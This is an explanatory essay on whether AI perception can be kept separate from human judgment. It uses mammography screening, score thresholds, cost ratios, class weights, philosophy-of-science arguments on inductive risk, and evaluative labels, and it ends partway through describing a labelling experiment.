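# Whether the line between machine perception and human judgment holds as AI systems improve

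## The division of labour and the argument for it

Many rules and proposals for the use of artificial intelligence (AI) assign perception to the machine and judgment to a person. The machine finds, measures and classifies things, and the person decides what the findings mean and what to do about them. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, the US rules on medical software and Chief Justice John Roberts's remarks on tennis line calls all rely on some version of this division. Whether it holds, and will continue to hold as AI systems improve, depends on several separate claims that people usually treat as one.

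Breast screening is a simple example of the division. Software and a radiologist both examine a woman's mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, a study of women in southern Sweden, describes how one commercial product, Transpara, does this. The software first evens out differences in brightness between images from different manufacturers' machines. Two modules then search for calcifications (small deposits of calcium) and for lumps in the soft tissue. The software combines their findings, scores each suspicious region from 1 to 100, and marks the region on the image if its score is above a level the user chooses (60 by default). It also scores the whole exam from 1 to 10, based on the most suspicious region. The radiologist looks at the images and the marks and decides whether to call the woman back for more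 tests.

Finding the spot is a perception task, which means reporting what is present in an image, sound or signal. Deciding whether to call the woman back is a judgment task, in which someone has to decide what a situation means under some standard or aim, or what to do about it. The number the software attaches to a region is a score, which expresses how likely something is to be present before anyone turns it into a yes or no. The level of 60 is a threshold, the score above which a system reports "present" or raises an alert. *Optimizing Artificial Intelligence Thresholds for Mammographic Lesion Detection* points out that how well the software works depends partly on where that threshold is set.

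A score can look like a probability without being one. According to *Identifying normal mammograms in a large screening population using artificial intelligence*, the makers of Transpara set its 1–10 scale so that about a tenth of all screening exams fall into each category. A score of 10 therefore means that an exam is among the most suspicious tenth. Radiologists in a large Swedish trial found five or six cancers per 1,000 women screened. Even if all those cancers had scored 10, only about six in every hundred women with that score would have had a cancer that screening found.

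A label is the category that a person assigns to an example in training data, or that a model assigns in its output. For example, Transpara's developers built and checked one version with about 180,000 mammograms labelled "normal" and 9,000 labelled "abnormal". Scaling means improving models with more computing power, data and training.

### Narayanan's three kinds of task

In 2019 Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, gave a talk called *How to recognize AI snake oil*. He sorted AI applications into three groups to help people tell which products work.

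His perception group contains song identification, reverse image search, face recognition, speech to text and medical diagnosis from scans. He added deepfakes as a closely related case. He said AI already matched or beat human accuracy at all of these and was still improving quickly. Under "automating judgment" he put spam filters, essay grading, content recommendation and the detection of hate speech and copyrighted material. He said AI was far from perfect at these tasks but getting better. He called the last group, predicting social outcomes such as who will commit another crime or do well in a job, "fundamentally dubious".

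He supported that last verdict with figures. In one competition, 457 researchers tried to predict how children's lives would turn out, using about 13,000 pieces of information on each family. The best models hardly beat a linear formula with four variables. COMPAS, a tool for estimating whether a defendant will reoffend, uses 137 pieces of information about a person and was correct about 65 percent of the time. A formula using only the person's age and number of prior offences was correct 67 percent of the time.

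In Narayanan's account, the groups differ mostly in whether there is a ground truth, a correct answer to check the output against. Two photographs either show the same person or they don't, so a model with enough examples and computing power will learn to tell. Reasonable people can disagree about whether a post is hate speech, so there is no comparable answer to check against. Predictions of social outcomes can't be checked when they are made because the outcomes haven't happened yet.

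This explains why AI got good at perception so quickly, but it is a much weaker reason for leaving everything else to people. If reasonable teachers disagree about what grade an essay deserves, neither a machine nor a teacher can grade it perfectly. The lack of a ground truth makes it hard to measure who grades better, but it doesn't show that people do. On prediction, Narayanan noted that simple formulas often beat experts with years of training, because people are "noisy" and give different answers to the same case. His slide describes the scheme as an "incomplete & crude but useful breakdown", and it leaves out robotics and game playing.

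Narayanan has since redrawn the line several times, mostly with Sayash Kapoor, his co-author at Princeton. *A sneak peek into the book*, a post in their newsletter AI Snake Oil, discusses content moderation. They gave two reasons not to let a model trained on Facebook's records of its moderators' decisions on millions of posts take over the job. The first was that AI is bad at context. Google's systems, for example, reported a father to the police over a photograph of his toddler's infection that he had taken for the doctor. Their deeper reason was that "AI can't make policy, only implement it." A model can learn where a line is once moderators have labelled thousands of examples on either side of it, but somebody has to draw the line, and new cases keep testing it. The complaint about context is about what AI can do, and better models could answer it. The point about policy is harder to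 classify. A model could certainly write a moderation policy. Narayanan and Kapoor seem to object that the policy would have to rest on our values, and it isn't obvious that this is a limit on ability.

For legal work, Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan (2024), in *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications*, replaced "perception" with "information processing", which covers summarising, translating, redacting and searching documents. They kept judgment and prediction as the other two groups, but added creativity and reasoning to judgment. Their test now had two parts: whether there is a clear correct answer, and whether the system's input contains the relevant information. They called the lines between the groups "blurry". In one of their examples, the parties in *Kaiser Aluminum Warrick v. US Magnesium* fought over how much to redact until a court decided, even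 though redaction sounds like clerical work.

The 2024 book *AI Snake Oil* draws its main contrast between generative AI, which produces text and images, and predictive AI, which forecasts what people will do. Narayanan, who co-wrote the book, told Lichtenberg (2026), in *Princeton's 'AI Snake Oil' author says the real fear isn't thinking machines*, that the "snake oil" criticism largely does not apply to generative AI.

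Narayanan's most recent version is *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a July keynote to machine-learning researchers in Seoul. He offered a hypothesis that he said needs testing: AI has "more or less caught up" with people in the internal representations behind perception, but not in those behind creativity and reasoning. The talk also drew a broader distinction between tasks whose results someone can verify and tasks whose results nobody can. Under this distinction, machines write and debug code, although this is not perception in any ordinary sense, while people work out what customers need and answer for the finished product. In an interview quoted in Kling's *AI Links, 7/18/2026* (2026), he went further, saying that AI will do any task that someone can specify precisely enough for it to count as a task.

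The person who gave the division one of its best-known formulations now assigns a good deal of reasoning to machines. The idea of a checkable answer has survived from 2019, but mostly without the idea that perception is machines' particular strength.

### Four stages of automation

An older framework comes from research on how people work with automated equipment. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, wanted an objective basis for deciding which functions of a system to automate, and how far. They distinguished four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and acting on the decision. A designer can automate each function to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic. An aircraft system might gather and analyse data without human help but leave every decision to the pilot.

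The two frameworks sort different things. Narayanan takes whole applications and asks whether their answers have a ground truth. Parasuraman and colleagues take one piece of work and cut it into steps. A spam filter belongs under judgment for Narayanan, while in the four-stage model it acquires a message, analyses it, selects a folder and moves the message there, all automatically. On the mammogram they compare like this:

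| Step in breast screening | Four-stage model | Narayanan's split |
|---|---|---|
| The machine takes the X-ray and the software evens out the brightness | Acquiring information | Preparation for perception |
| The software scores each region from 1 to 100 | Analysing information | Perception |
| Someone, or something, concludes that the spot is probably cancer | Analysing information | Perception ("medical diagnosis from scans") |
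| The radiologist decides whether to call the woman back | Selecting a decision | Judgment, if reasonable doctors can disagree |
| The clinic calls her back and does the tests | Acting | Not covered |

Diagnosis is hard to classify as either perception or judgment. Narayanan counts diagnosis from scans as perception, which arguably fits his own test, since a laboratory can examine the tissue to determine whether the spot was cancer. But a diagnosis is also a conclusion about what a finding means, and many doctors would call reaching one the core of their judgment. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, draws the line earlier. Its "perceptual tasks" are those in which a system flags findings in images or during procedures. It classes compiling a list of possible diagnoses from unstructured information as open-ended reasoning, along with planning the treatment.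 "The machine perceives and the doctor judges" can therefore describe both a clinic where the software only marks a spot and one where it identifies the spot as cancer.

The mark on the image is also hard to classify. Circling a region looks like analysis, but the software does this only when the score passes 60, which is already a small decision about what deserves a radiologist's attention.

### The argument in five premises

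The conclusion that most defenders of the division want is that machines should do the perceiving and people should keep the judging. Spelled out, the argument for it has five premises:

1. A perceptual output reports what is there and takes no stand on what matters.
2. A person given that report has what is needed to judge.
3. Machines perceive better than they judge, and scaling will not change this.
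4. People should keep judgment whatever machines can do, because someone must answer for it.
5. The person given the report does in fact judge.

Premise 1 makes the software's work appear separate from the radiologist's. If it is true, a clinic more worried about missing a cancer and one more worried about needless biopsies can use the same software with the same settings and apply their own priorities afterwards. If it is false, some of the judging happens before the radiologist sees the image.

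Premise 2 can fail even when every report is accurate. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (Hill, 2026) is about company executives, but the problem it describes applies here too. Hill imagines an analyst who writes a careful assessment, an AI system that summarises it accurately, a manager who turns the summary into a briefing, and an executive who approves the recommendation. Although nobody has made an obvious mistake, the doubts and assumptions in the original may have been lost along the way, leaving the executive without the grounds the decision needs. Hill's argument is theoretical, with no experiment behind it, but the same loss is easy to picture in mammography, where a radiologist who sees only a mark cannot tell whether the score was 61 or 99. Hill also defines forming a judgment as working out "what is happening, what matters and what action is warranted".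 On that definition, a person who takes "what is happening" from a machine has handed over part of the judgment.

Premise 3 makes a claim about the abilities of present systems and a forecast about those of future ones, and test results bear on both. Read literally, it compares machines' judgment only with their own perception. A machine could perceive superbly, judge merely well, and still judge better than the average radiologist. The premise therefore supports leaving judgment to people only if people judge better than machines and continue to do so as the models improve.

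Premise 4 is about authority, and no test score can settle it. Hill defines authority as permission to commit an organisation to something, and accountability as the obligation to explain one's actions to a forum that can question and evaluate them. Neither follows from being good at the task. Narayanan argues this view strongly in his keynote. He says a future in which AI systems own and run companies and hire and fire people would be dystopian whether or not the systems are aligned, meaning that they pursue the goals people want them to. He objects to the damage to human dignity and democratic governance, which a more capable system would not remove.

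Either of these premises can fail while the other holds. If software turns out to make better recall decisions than radiologists, premise 3 is seriously weakened, but a woman whose cancer the clinic missed may still be owed an explanation from a person who had the power to decide otherwise. If instead a legislature finds a satisfactory way to hold the software's manufacturer accountable for every recall decision, the main reason for premise 4 is gone, but a hospital would still have good reason to keep its radiologists in charge for as long as they decide better than the software.

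The two are easy to confuse because today they often recommend the same thing. In radiology, they may have started to recommend different things. In *AI as Normal Technology*, his slides for the World Bank, Narayanan observed that projections show radiology jobs growing for decades, and that this "does not seem to be because of any identified capability" at which radiologists beat AI. He suggested that jobs may be more than bundles of tasks. Elsewhere in the slides, on how governments should adopt AI, he asked whether legitimacy comes from procedures or from competence. Someone who answers "competence" will find premise 4 hard to defend once premise 3 no longer holds.

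Premise 5 is a factual claim about people, and the division of labour serves no purpose if it is false. Parasuraman and colleagues warned in 2000 that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity", so a designer can't assume that a radiologist with software thinks the same way as one without it, with only the searching removed. Narayanan compares the worker of the future to a crane operator, who decides where the beam goes while the machine does the lifting. But he also described to Lichtenberg a worse outcome, which AI ethicists call a "moral crumple zone". Just as the front of a car crumples to protect the rest of it, the person nominally in charge of an automated system takes the blame when it fails, despite lacking the visibility or authority to control it. That person is accountable for the judgment, as premise 4 requires, but did not make it.

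## Scores, costs and thresholds

According to premise 1, a perceptual output includes no judgment about what matters. The simplest place to test this is the step where software uses a score to determine whether to mark a mammogram.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory describes the step precisely. Engineers developed it in the 1940s and 1950s for radar, where an operator had to decide whether a faint trace was an aircraft or noise, and psychologists soon borrowed it to study human perception. The theory assumes that a single number can express how much evidence each case gives the detector. Because of noise, the evidence is sometimes strong when there is no target and weak when there is one. As long as the two ranges of evidence overlap, no cut-off avoids every error.

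A detector's performance depends on its sensitivity and its criterion. Sensitivity is how well the evidence separates the two classes. Researchers usually measure it as the distance between the average evidence levels of the two classes, in standard deviations, which measure how widely values scatter. (In medicine, sensitivity instead means the share of real cases that a test catches.) The criterion is the level of evidence above which the detector answers yes.

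Suppose the evidence from healthy breasts follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The evidence from breasts with cancer follows the same curve, but with an average of 2. With the criterion at 1, halfway between the averages, the detector flags 84 percent of the cancers (hits) and 16 percent of the healthy women (false alarms). With the criterion at 2, it flags 50 percent of the cancers and 2.3 percent of the healthy women. The images, the software and the sensitivity, meaning the distance between the two averages, are the same in both cases.

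A developer needs better images, more data or a better model to increase sensitivity, but can move the criterion without any of these. Because cancer is rare in screening, the halfway point produces far more false alarms than missed cancers, even though both error rates are 16 percent there. At a rate of six cancers per 1,000 women, close to what radiologists found in the Swedish trial, 60 of every 10,000 women screened have cancer. A criterion of 1 catches 50 of them and flags nearly 1,600 healthy women, while a criterion of 2 catches 30 and flags about 230. The higher criterion therefore misses 20 more cancers but spares about 1,350 women a needless alarm, and a clinic cannot determine from the images whether that is a good trade.

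### The threshold that minimises cost

If the clinic can say how bad each error is, it can calculate where to put the threshold. The calculation assumes that the software's scores are calibrated, so that about one in twenty of the women who score 5 percent has cancer, and that correct decisions have zero cost. Its inputs are a woman's score (p), the cost of a needless recall (C_FP, for "false positive") and the cost of a missed cancer (C_FN, for "false negative").

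Recalling her is a mistake only if she is healthy, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Sending her home is a mistake only if she has cancer, so its expected cost is p × C_FN. Recall is the cheaper choice when

p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP,

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

Suppose a woman's scan scores 5 percent. If a missed cancer counts as 50 times worse than a needless recall, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2 percent, and the clinic recalls her. If it counts as 10 times worse, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9 percent, and the clinic does not. The decision changes at a ratio of 19, so clinics with ratios on either side of 19 can fully accept the same score and still decide differently.

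The same calculation gives the best criterion for the imaginary detector above, again with 60 cancers among 10,000 women:

| How many times worse a missed cancer is than a needless recall | Best criterion | Cancers flagged, out of 60 | Healthy women flagged, out of 9,940 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 166 | 1 | 50 | 1,577 |
| 50 | 1.6 | 39 | 545 |
| 22 | 2 | 30 | 226 |
| 10 | 2.4 | 21 | 81 |

If one manufacturer thinks a missed cancer is 10 times worse than a needless recall and another thinks it is 50 times worse, the first would ship a product that flags about half as many cancers as the second's. A radiologist comparing the two might reasonably conclude that the second product sees better, although both distinguish cancer from non-cancer equally well. So premise 1 is false of the mark on the image. The mark means the evidence is strong enough given somebody's view of how bad each kind of error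 is, and the radiologist may not know whose view.

The formula works only with calibrated scores. *A Machine-learning based Probabilistic Perspective on Dynamic Security Assessment* (2019), a study of software that predicts whether a power grid will stay secure after a fault, tested cost-based thresholds on calibrated and uncalibrated scores. The thresholds reduced risk when the scores were calibrated. With uncalibrated scores the risk stayed high, and it was highest when one error cost far more than the other, as it does in cancer screening. Transpara's 1–10 exam score can't be used in the formula because it is only a ranking.

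### Prediction and judgment as an economic model

The formula has a part that looks like perception (p) and a part that looks like judgment (the costs). *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019) builds a theory on this separation that makes the line between machine and human work precise. It starts from the textbook account of choice under uncertainty, in which a decision-maker picks an action x without knowing the state of the world, θ. Each combination of action and state has a payoff, u(x, θ). A prediction is a signal that changes the probabilities of the states, and the best action has the highest average payoff under those probabilities.

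The textbook takes the payoffs as given. Agrawal and colleagues ask how people work them out, and call that work "judgment". In their example, a bank sees a credit card transaction that may be fraudulent. If the bank were certain whether it was, it would know what to do. Because it is uncertain, it has to work out how bad it is to refuse an honest customer and how bad it is to approve a thief. In their radiology example, a machine gives a mass in a patient's liver a 66.6 percent chance of being benign, a 33.3 percent chance of being malignant and a 0.1 percent chance of not being real. Judgment means working out the payoffs of doing a biopsy and of doing nothing in each of the three cases.

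This definition of judgment is narrower than most people's. For the economists, "The spot is probably cancer" is a prediction, even if a doctor needs years of training to make it well. Once the probabilities and payoffs are both available, choosing the action is arithmetic. Narayanan's groups and the four-stage model left unclear where diagnosis belongs. The economists' definition counts it as prediction, and so assigns the machine a large part of what doctors call their judgment.

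The model's main result is that prediction and judgment are generally complements, so more of one makes the other more valuable, as long as judgment isn't too difficult. A bank that can't tell fraud from honest purchases has to treat every transaction alike, so it gains little from thinking hard about each kind of error. That thinking becomes more useful once a machine can tell them apart. Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay later applied this argument to war. But the result does not cover every kind of judgment. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018), in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, imagine a choice between a safe action and a risky one. Without a good prediction, people choose the safe action, so the useful skill is spotting a hidden opportunity that would justify the risk. Better prediction leads them to take the risk more often, which makes that skill less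 valuable and the skill of spotting hidden costs more valuable.

The separation depends on strong assumptions. In the 2019 model, the possible states are fixed in advance, the machine's probabilities do not depend on anyone's payoffs, and only people can work out the payoffs. Agrawal and colleagues also assume that human judgment is accurate, though they note that behavioural economists have found many biases in it.

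One objection is that someone has to choose what to predict. A bank could train its software to predict which charges customers will dispute, because its records contain disputes. But some customers never notice a theft, and others dispute purchases they have forgotten making. Choosing disputes as the target favours customers who read their statements. The 2019 chapter explicitly leaves this choice, which it calls "the choice of surrogates", out of the model, but describes it as an important design variable.

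The economists' own work also shows that the best design for a prediction machine depends on the judgment of the people using it. They consider a machine that can make predictions more often only by being less reliable, and ask whether people with better judgment should prefer frequency or reliability. They reach different answers in two papers. In the 2019 chapter, they conclude that better judgment makes accuracy more valuable relative to frequency. In the 2018 paper, they find that when people are better at spotting hidden costs, the best machine often makes more predictions and gets more of them wrong, because the people will catch some of the errors. In either case, an engineer can't pick the best predictor without knowing something about the payoffs and the person judging them.

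The other objection, which Agrawal and colleagues accept, is that machines can predict payoffs too. Each time a person overrules a machine because of a hidden cost, the machine gets data, and with enough examples it can learn when such costs arise. Prediction then replaces some of the person's judgment. They name three limits to this: some events, such as presidential elections, are too rare to provide enough examples; privacy keeps some data out of reach; and workers have a reason to sabotage the training if its purpose is to replace them. All three limits concern the supply of data, so they are a weak basis for a permanent line between people and machines.

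A further difficulty with learning payoffs from choices, though, is that different beliefs and values can lead to the same choice. A radiologist who recalls a woman may think that cancer is fairly likely, or may think it unlikely but be very worried about missing it. A recall fits a belief that the chance of cancer is 9 percent with a cost ratio just over 10, and it also fits a belief of 2 percent with a ratio of 50. A model can imitate the radiologist without distinguishing between these explanations. But if its own estimate of the risk is better than the radiologist's, the belief and the values must be separated, because the model should copy the values and discard the mistaken belief. Today's language models can ask the radiologist which explanation is right.

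Machines already do some of this work commercially. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (Hill, 2026) discusses Jev, a TypeSafe AI model that returns decisions with probabilities for other software to act on. TypeSafe suggests using it for scoring, routing and judging, with thresholds that determine when the software acts alone and when it refers a case to a person. Hill adds a step that the economists' model lacks. Evaluation means assessing something against a criterion, which a machine can do at little expense, while organisational judgement means deciding which grounds matter at all. A new line could plausibly be drawn there, but it would leave less to people than the old one did. The threshold for referring cases now also determines how much judging people do. The 2018 paper reaches a related result from limited attention alone. People with too many decisions to watch will leave some to the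 machine, even where their own input would have improved them.

### Whether accepting a hypothesis requires values

Philosophers of science had argued about the same separation decades earlier, with a scientist in place of the machine. *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (Rudner, 1953) argues that scientific method itself requires value judgments. It doesn't rely on the fact that scientists have feelings and choose their topics, since an opponent could say that neither belongs to the method. Scientists, as scientists, accept or reject hypotheses, but evidence never verifies a hypothesis completely. A scientist who accepts one has therefore decided that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how serious, "in the typically ethical sense", a mistake would be. We would want to be much surer that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that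 a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

The philosopher Carl Hempel later called the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk". In a hospital, the error can be a false positive or a false negative, and C_FP and C_FN represent how bad each would be.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that accepting hypotheses would require values and concluded that scientists should not accept hypotheses. He imagined a batch of polio vaccine that may contain live virus. A doctor wants to inoculate a child with it and a vet wants to inoculate a monkey. Evidence good enough for the monkey may not be good enough for the child, so a scientist who declares the batch safe, or unsafe, will give either the doctor or the vet the wrong answer. Using the strictest standard doesn't help, because it is too strict for the vet. The scientist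 should report the probability that the batch is free of virus and let the doctor and the vet each apply their own values.

Premise 1 is true only if software behaves like Jeffrey's scientist, with the two clinics as his doctor and vet. Jeffrey argued that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses, not accept or reject them. Software does this when it reports a calibrated score, but when it marks an image it accepts a hypothesis.

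Rudner had anticipated the reply. He wrote that determining that the probability is p means accepting the hypothesis that it is p, and that accepting hypotheses requires values. Jeffrey answered that accepting this hypothesis is no more the scientist's job than accepting any other. But he considered the objection one of the strongest against his view, and admitted that the difficulties might be fatal to it.

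Jeffrey seems to be right about an individual estimate. A skater can be 80 percent confident that the ice will hold without first accepting a second hypothesis about her own confidence, and software can calculate a probability of 5 percent for a scan without accepting any hypothesis. Rudner's point is stronger when applied to a hospital's decision to use the software. Somebody first has to conclude that its 5 percent estimates are roughly accurate. That means accepting an uncertain hypothesis, and a mistake could harm patients. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) makes this point about Narayanan's example, the contest to predict children's lives. Wrongly concluding that life outcomes are hard to predict could leave families with worse policies, while wrongly concluding that they are easy to predict could waste public money and harm the people the policies were meant to help.

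Advisers also have to put their probabilities in a form that others can use. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, revives Rudner's conclusion partly for this reason. Software developers have the same problem. A developer who sorts scores into ten categories, or into "low", "medium" and "high", has to set a small threshold at every boundary.

Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, applied the argument to choices that scientists make before they have a hypothesis to accept. Her main example resembles medical imaging. In 1978 toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study of rats that had eaten dioxin, a toxic pollutant, for two years. Pathologists examined slides of the rats' livers for tumours. Another pathologist read the same slides for the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1980, and seven more read them in 1990 at the request of the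 paper industry. Among the 50 rats given the middle dose, pathologists found tumours in 20 at the first reading, 27 at the second and 9 at the third.

All of these experts were doing a perception task, reporting what was on a slide. The seven in 1990 had a new classification system that was supposed to make such slides clearer, but they still had to settle disagreements by majority vote. Douglas argues that a pathologist with a borderline slide has to favour one reading or the other. Calling it healthy risks regulation too lax to protect the public, and calling it a tumour risks burdening industry unnecessarily. The 1990 reading led to looser regulation in Maine.

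The numbers alone do not show that values caused the disagreement, since experts can also differ because the slides are hard to read. Jeffrey could add that each pathologist should have reported a probability for each slide. That would help with borderline cases, but the pathologists would still need to agree on what counts as a tumour before giving its probability. The toxicologists would also still have had to choose how many rats to use, and a group of 50 is too small to reveal an effect that produces cancer in one more rat in a hundred.

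Douglas limits her own claim. Values help scientists decide which errors to risk, but they do not count as evidence, and "I want X to be true, therefore X is true" remains a bad argument. Scientists can ignore values when there is almost no chance of error, or when an error would harm nobody outside the laboratory.

### Costs in the training

Douglas's argument applies concretely to machine learning, because a developer often has to write how serious an error is into the software as a number. During training, a loss function measures how far a model's scores are from the correct labels, and the training procedure adjusts the model to reduce the total loss. If the developer multiplies the loss on every cancer by 50, a multiplier called a class weight, training will adjust the model much more strongly to avoid low scores for cancers.

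Karaca (2021), in *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling*, argues that choices like this make social values part of building a classifier as well as using one. The training data never determine a single correct model, so modellers have to decide which errors matter more, and Karaca thinks this requires social value judgments.

A class weight can produce exactly the same decisions as a threshold. With the usual logarithmic loss and enough data, a weight of 50 on cancers turns a true probability of 5 percent into a score of about 72 percent. A clinic that then recalls every woman above 50 percent makes the same decisions as one that uses unweighted scores and a threshold of about 2 percent. *mlr Tutorial* (2016), a guide to a machine-learning software package, gives the formula for converting between the two. But the clinic with the weighted model sees an alarming score of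 72 percent, which looks like the woman's probability of cancer even though that probability is only 5 percent.

Developers can build a cost ratio into a model without considering how bad each kind of error is. *Machine Learning Classifiers Do Not Improve the Prediction of Academic Risk* (2018) describes models that predict which Australian pupils will fall below the expected standard. The models count an error on a pupil below the standard six times as much as an error on one who meets it, because pupils who meet it are about six times as common. This weighting is a sensible way to stop a model from ignoring the smaller group, but anyone who uses the output at the default threshold of 50 percent is also treating a missed struggling pupil as six times as bad as a false alarm.

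The mix of training examples has the same effect as a weight. About one in 21 of the mammograms used to develop one version of Transpara was "abnormal", while radiologists find cancer in about one in 170 women screened. Suppose "abnormal" meant cancer and a developer trained a model on such a mix without correcting for it. A score of 5 percent would then correspond to a 5 percent chance of cancer in the training mix but about a 0.6 percent chance in the screening clinic.

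Instead of building the costs into training, a developer can train without weights, get the best probabilities possible, and apply the costs afterwards through the threshold. There is evidence that this works better. *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches using neural networks trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, on the assumption that missing a case is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. One version used the 99-to-1 weights in training, while the other trained without them and had its predictions adjusted afterwards. The researchers scored both with the 99-to-1 weights, which ought to have favoured the first version, yet the second did better in every run and at every stage of training. They found the same pattern on a standard set of everyday images.

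Their explanation is that a classifier has to both learn to tell cases apart and choose what to report, and that weights suited to the choice can impair the learning. Heavy weights push all the predictions of pneumonia upwards, and once they are high, the model gains less from telling a likely case from a very likely one. Keeping the costs out of perception was better engineering in these two applications, as well as a cleaner division of labour, though two is a small sample. This weakens Karaca's argument, at least about class weights.

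Unweighted training still involves an assumption about how much each error matters. *Class-Weighted Classification* (2020) points out that the ordinary measure of error is the weighted measure with every weight set to 1. For a model that gives only a yes or no, equal weights treat both errors as equally bad. For a model that reports probabilities, the emphasis depends on the loss function. A loss function that rewards honest probabilities is an average over all possible thresholds, and different loss functions stress different ones. Squared error treats all thresholds alike, while logarithmic loss puts extra stress on those near 0 and 100 percent. A perfect model would satisfy both, but a real one makes mistakes, and the loss function affects whether they fall near the 2 percent threshold that matters to a screening clinic or near 50 percent, where the clinic has no decision to make.

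Philosophers disagree about how much to conclude from choices like these. Johnson, in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, argues that values can enter even through a preference for simple models, as well as through the data and the final decisions. In one of Johnson's examples, trials of a sleeping drug made the simplifying assumption that men and women metabolise it alike, which led women to take doses that were too high. Sterkenburg, in *Values in Machine Learning*, replies that some of these arguments move too quickly. Data can never settle which model is right, but social values need not decide everything the data leave open, because engineers often have good reasons to expect one algorithm to be more accurate than another. He agrees, though, that putting those reasons into practice always involves other value judgments. On this view, the choice of a loss function can be mostly technical and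 still slightly favour some patients.

### How far calibrated scores repair premise 1

If software reports a calibrated probability instead of a mark, the clinic rather than the manufacturer decides how to weigh missed cancers against needless recalls. Two clinics with different priorities can then use the same software, as stated in premise 1. This works even for a weighted model if the developer discloses the weight. With a weight of 50, a clinic can divide the odds by 50 to turn a reported 72 percent back into about 5 percent. Reporting probabilities largely solves the problem in the step from score to finding, provided the radiologist sees the number and the clinic has a view on how many needless recalls it would accept to avoid one missed cancer.

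A score can be calibrated and still be useless, however. Software that gave every woman a score of 0.6 percent would be perfectly calibrated in a population where six in 1,000 have cancer, but its scores would not distinguish the women with cancer from the rest. Two useful models can also both be calibrated and disagree about the same woman. One might use only the image and give her 5 percent, while another also uses family history and divides the women with images like hers into equal groups at 1 percent and 9 percent. With a threshold of 2 percent, the first model would lead to recalling all of these women and the second only half. More information usually improves predictions, so the second model is probably preferable, but somebody still has to decide which facts about a woman the software may use.

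Checking the calibration is hard too, especially near the thresholds that matter. Among 1,000 women who each score 2 percent, about 20 should have cancer, but chance alone could easily produce anything from 11 to 29. A hospital that finds 20 cancers among them therefore can't rule out a true rate of 1.3 percent or 3 percent. At a cost ratio of 50, the lower rate would mean sending the women home and the higher rate would mean recalling them. Someone has to decide whether the check was good enough, as Rudner would have expected.

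The remaining gap in premise 1 is that the score is a probability of whatever the developers labelled as cancer. A clinic can decide for itself how bad it is to miss "a cancer". But if the developers gave the same label to a tumour that would have killed a woman and one that would never have troubled her, the score doesn't distinguish between them, so no threshold can separate them.

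## Labels that contain a verdict

When developers decide what to label as cancer, they make part of the clinic's judgment before the software scores any images. How much they decide in advance depends partly on the word they use for the label.

### Words that describe and evaluate at once

Bernard Williams's *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985) discusses "thick" concepts, such as treachery, brutality and courage, which both describe and evaluate. A "thin" concept such as "wrong" evaluates but describes almost nothing. If you call a man cruel, you say roughly that he makes others suffer and doesn't mind, and you also condemn him. Williams called thick concepts "world-guided", because the facts determine whether they apply, and "action-guiding", because applying one usually gives people a reason to act.

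Philosophers disagree about whether the descriptive part of a word like "cruel" can be separated from the evaluative part. R. M. Hare thought someone could learn to pick out cruel acts without condemning them. John McDowell doubted it. He argued that the acts we call cruel may have nothing in common that an outsider could spot without understanding why we object to them, so a person who had only memorised past examples wouldn't know how to classify new ones. If Hare is right, a machine can identify cruel acts and people can decide whether to condemn them. Trained models do classify new examples fairly well, but this may not support Hare, because the people who labelled the training examples were evaluating as they went, and a model may have learned to predict their evaluations.

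Labels in actual use range from almost purely descriptive to almost purely evaluative:

| Label | What a labeller has to settle | How much evaluation is involved |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | Whether the thing is a machine for carrying people or goods | Very little, although a child's pedal car is a borderline case |
| Large dog | How big is big | Little, but a dog that is large for a city flat may not be large for a farm |
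| Aggressive dog | Whether bared teeth mean that it will bite, is frightened or is playing | Some, because the word suggests that somebody should restrain the dog |
| Threat | Who might suffer harm, how likely it is, and whether it is serious enough to worry about | A lot, because calling something a threat is usually a reason to act against it |

A system can score "vehicle" and "threat" at 90 percent each, which makes them look like the same kind of measurement. *FairLens* (2026), a benchmark for bias in models that interpret images, includes the question "Does this person look like a threat in this image?" Calibrating the score for "threat" doesn't remove the evaluation in the label. If a model learned "threat" from people's labels, a calibrated score of 90 percent means that the labellers would call about nine in ten people given that score threats, not that nine in ten would hurt anybody.

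### Asking about features and asking about the rule

A defender of premise 1 could accept all this and tell developers to avoid thick words. The machine would report plain features, and a person or a simple formula would apply the rule. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) tested whether that works when people supply the labels.

The researchers invented four codes, each of which prohibited anything with at least one of three features. The pet code banned dogs from an apartment building if they were large, badly groomed or aggressive-looking. The dress code prohibited high skin exposure, text or pictures on clothing, and short shorts or skirts. A school meal broke the meal code if it was high in sugar, contained a lot of fried food, or had less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables. A comment broke the forum code if it was negative about characteristics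 such as race or religion, threatened anyone, or used obscene language. The researchers wanted features that a model could plausibly learn to classify, so they left out any that required specialist knowledge or guesses about intentions, and they rejected "sexually provocative" for the dress code. Words such as "aggressive" still involved some evaluation.

Each code came with 2,000 images or comments, and 20 people labelled every item in each condition. In the descriptive condition, people said whether each of the three features was present, without seeing the rule. The researchers then applied the rule to their answers, counting even one "yes" as a violation. In the normative condition, people read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then ticked the features that justified their answer.

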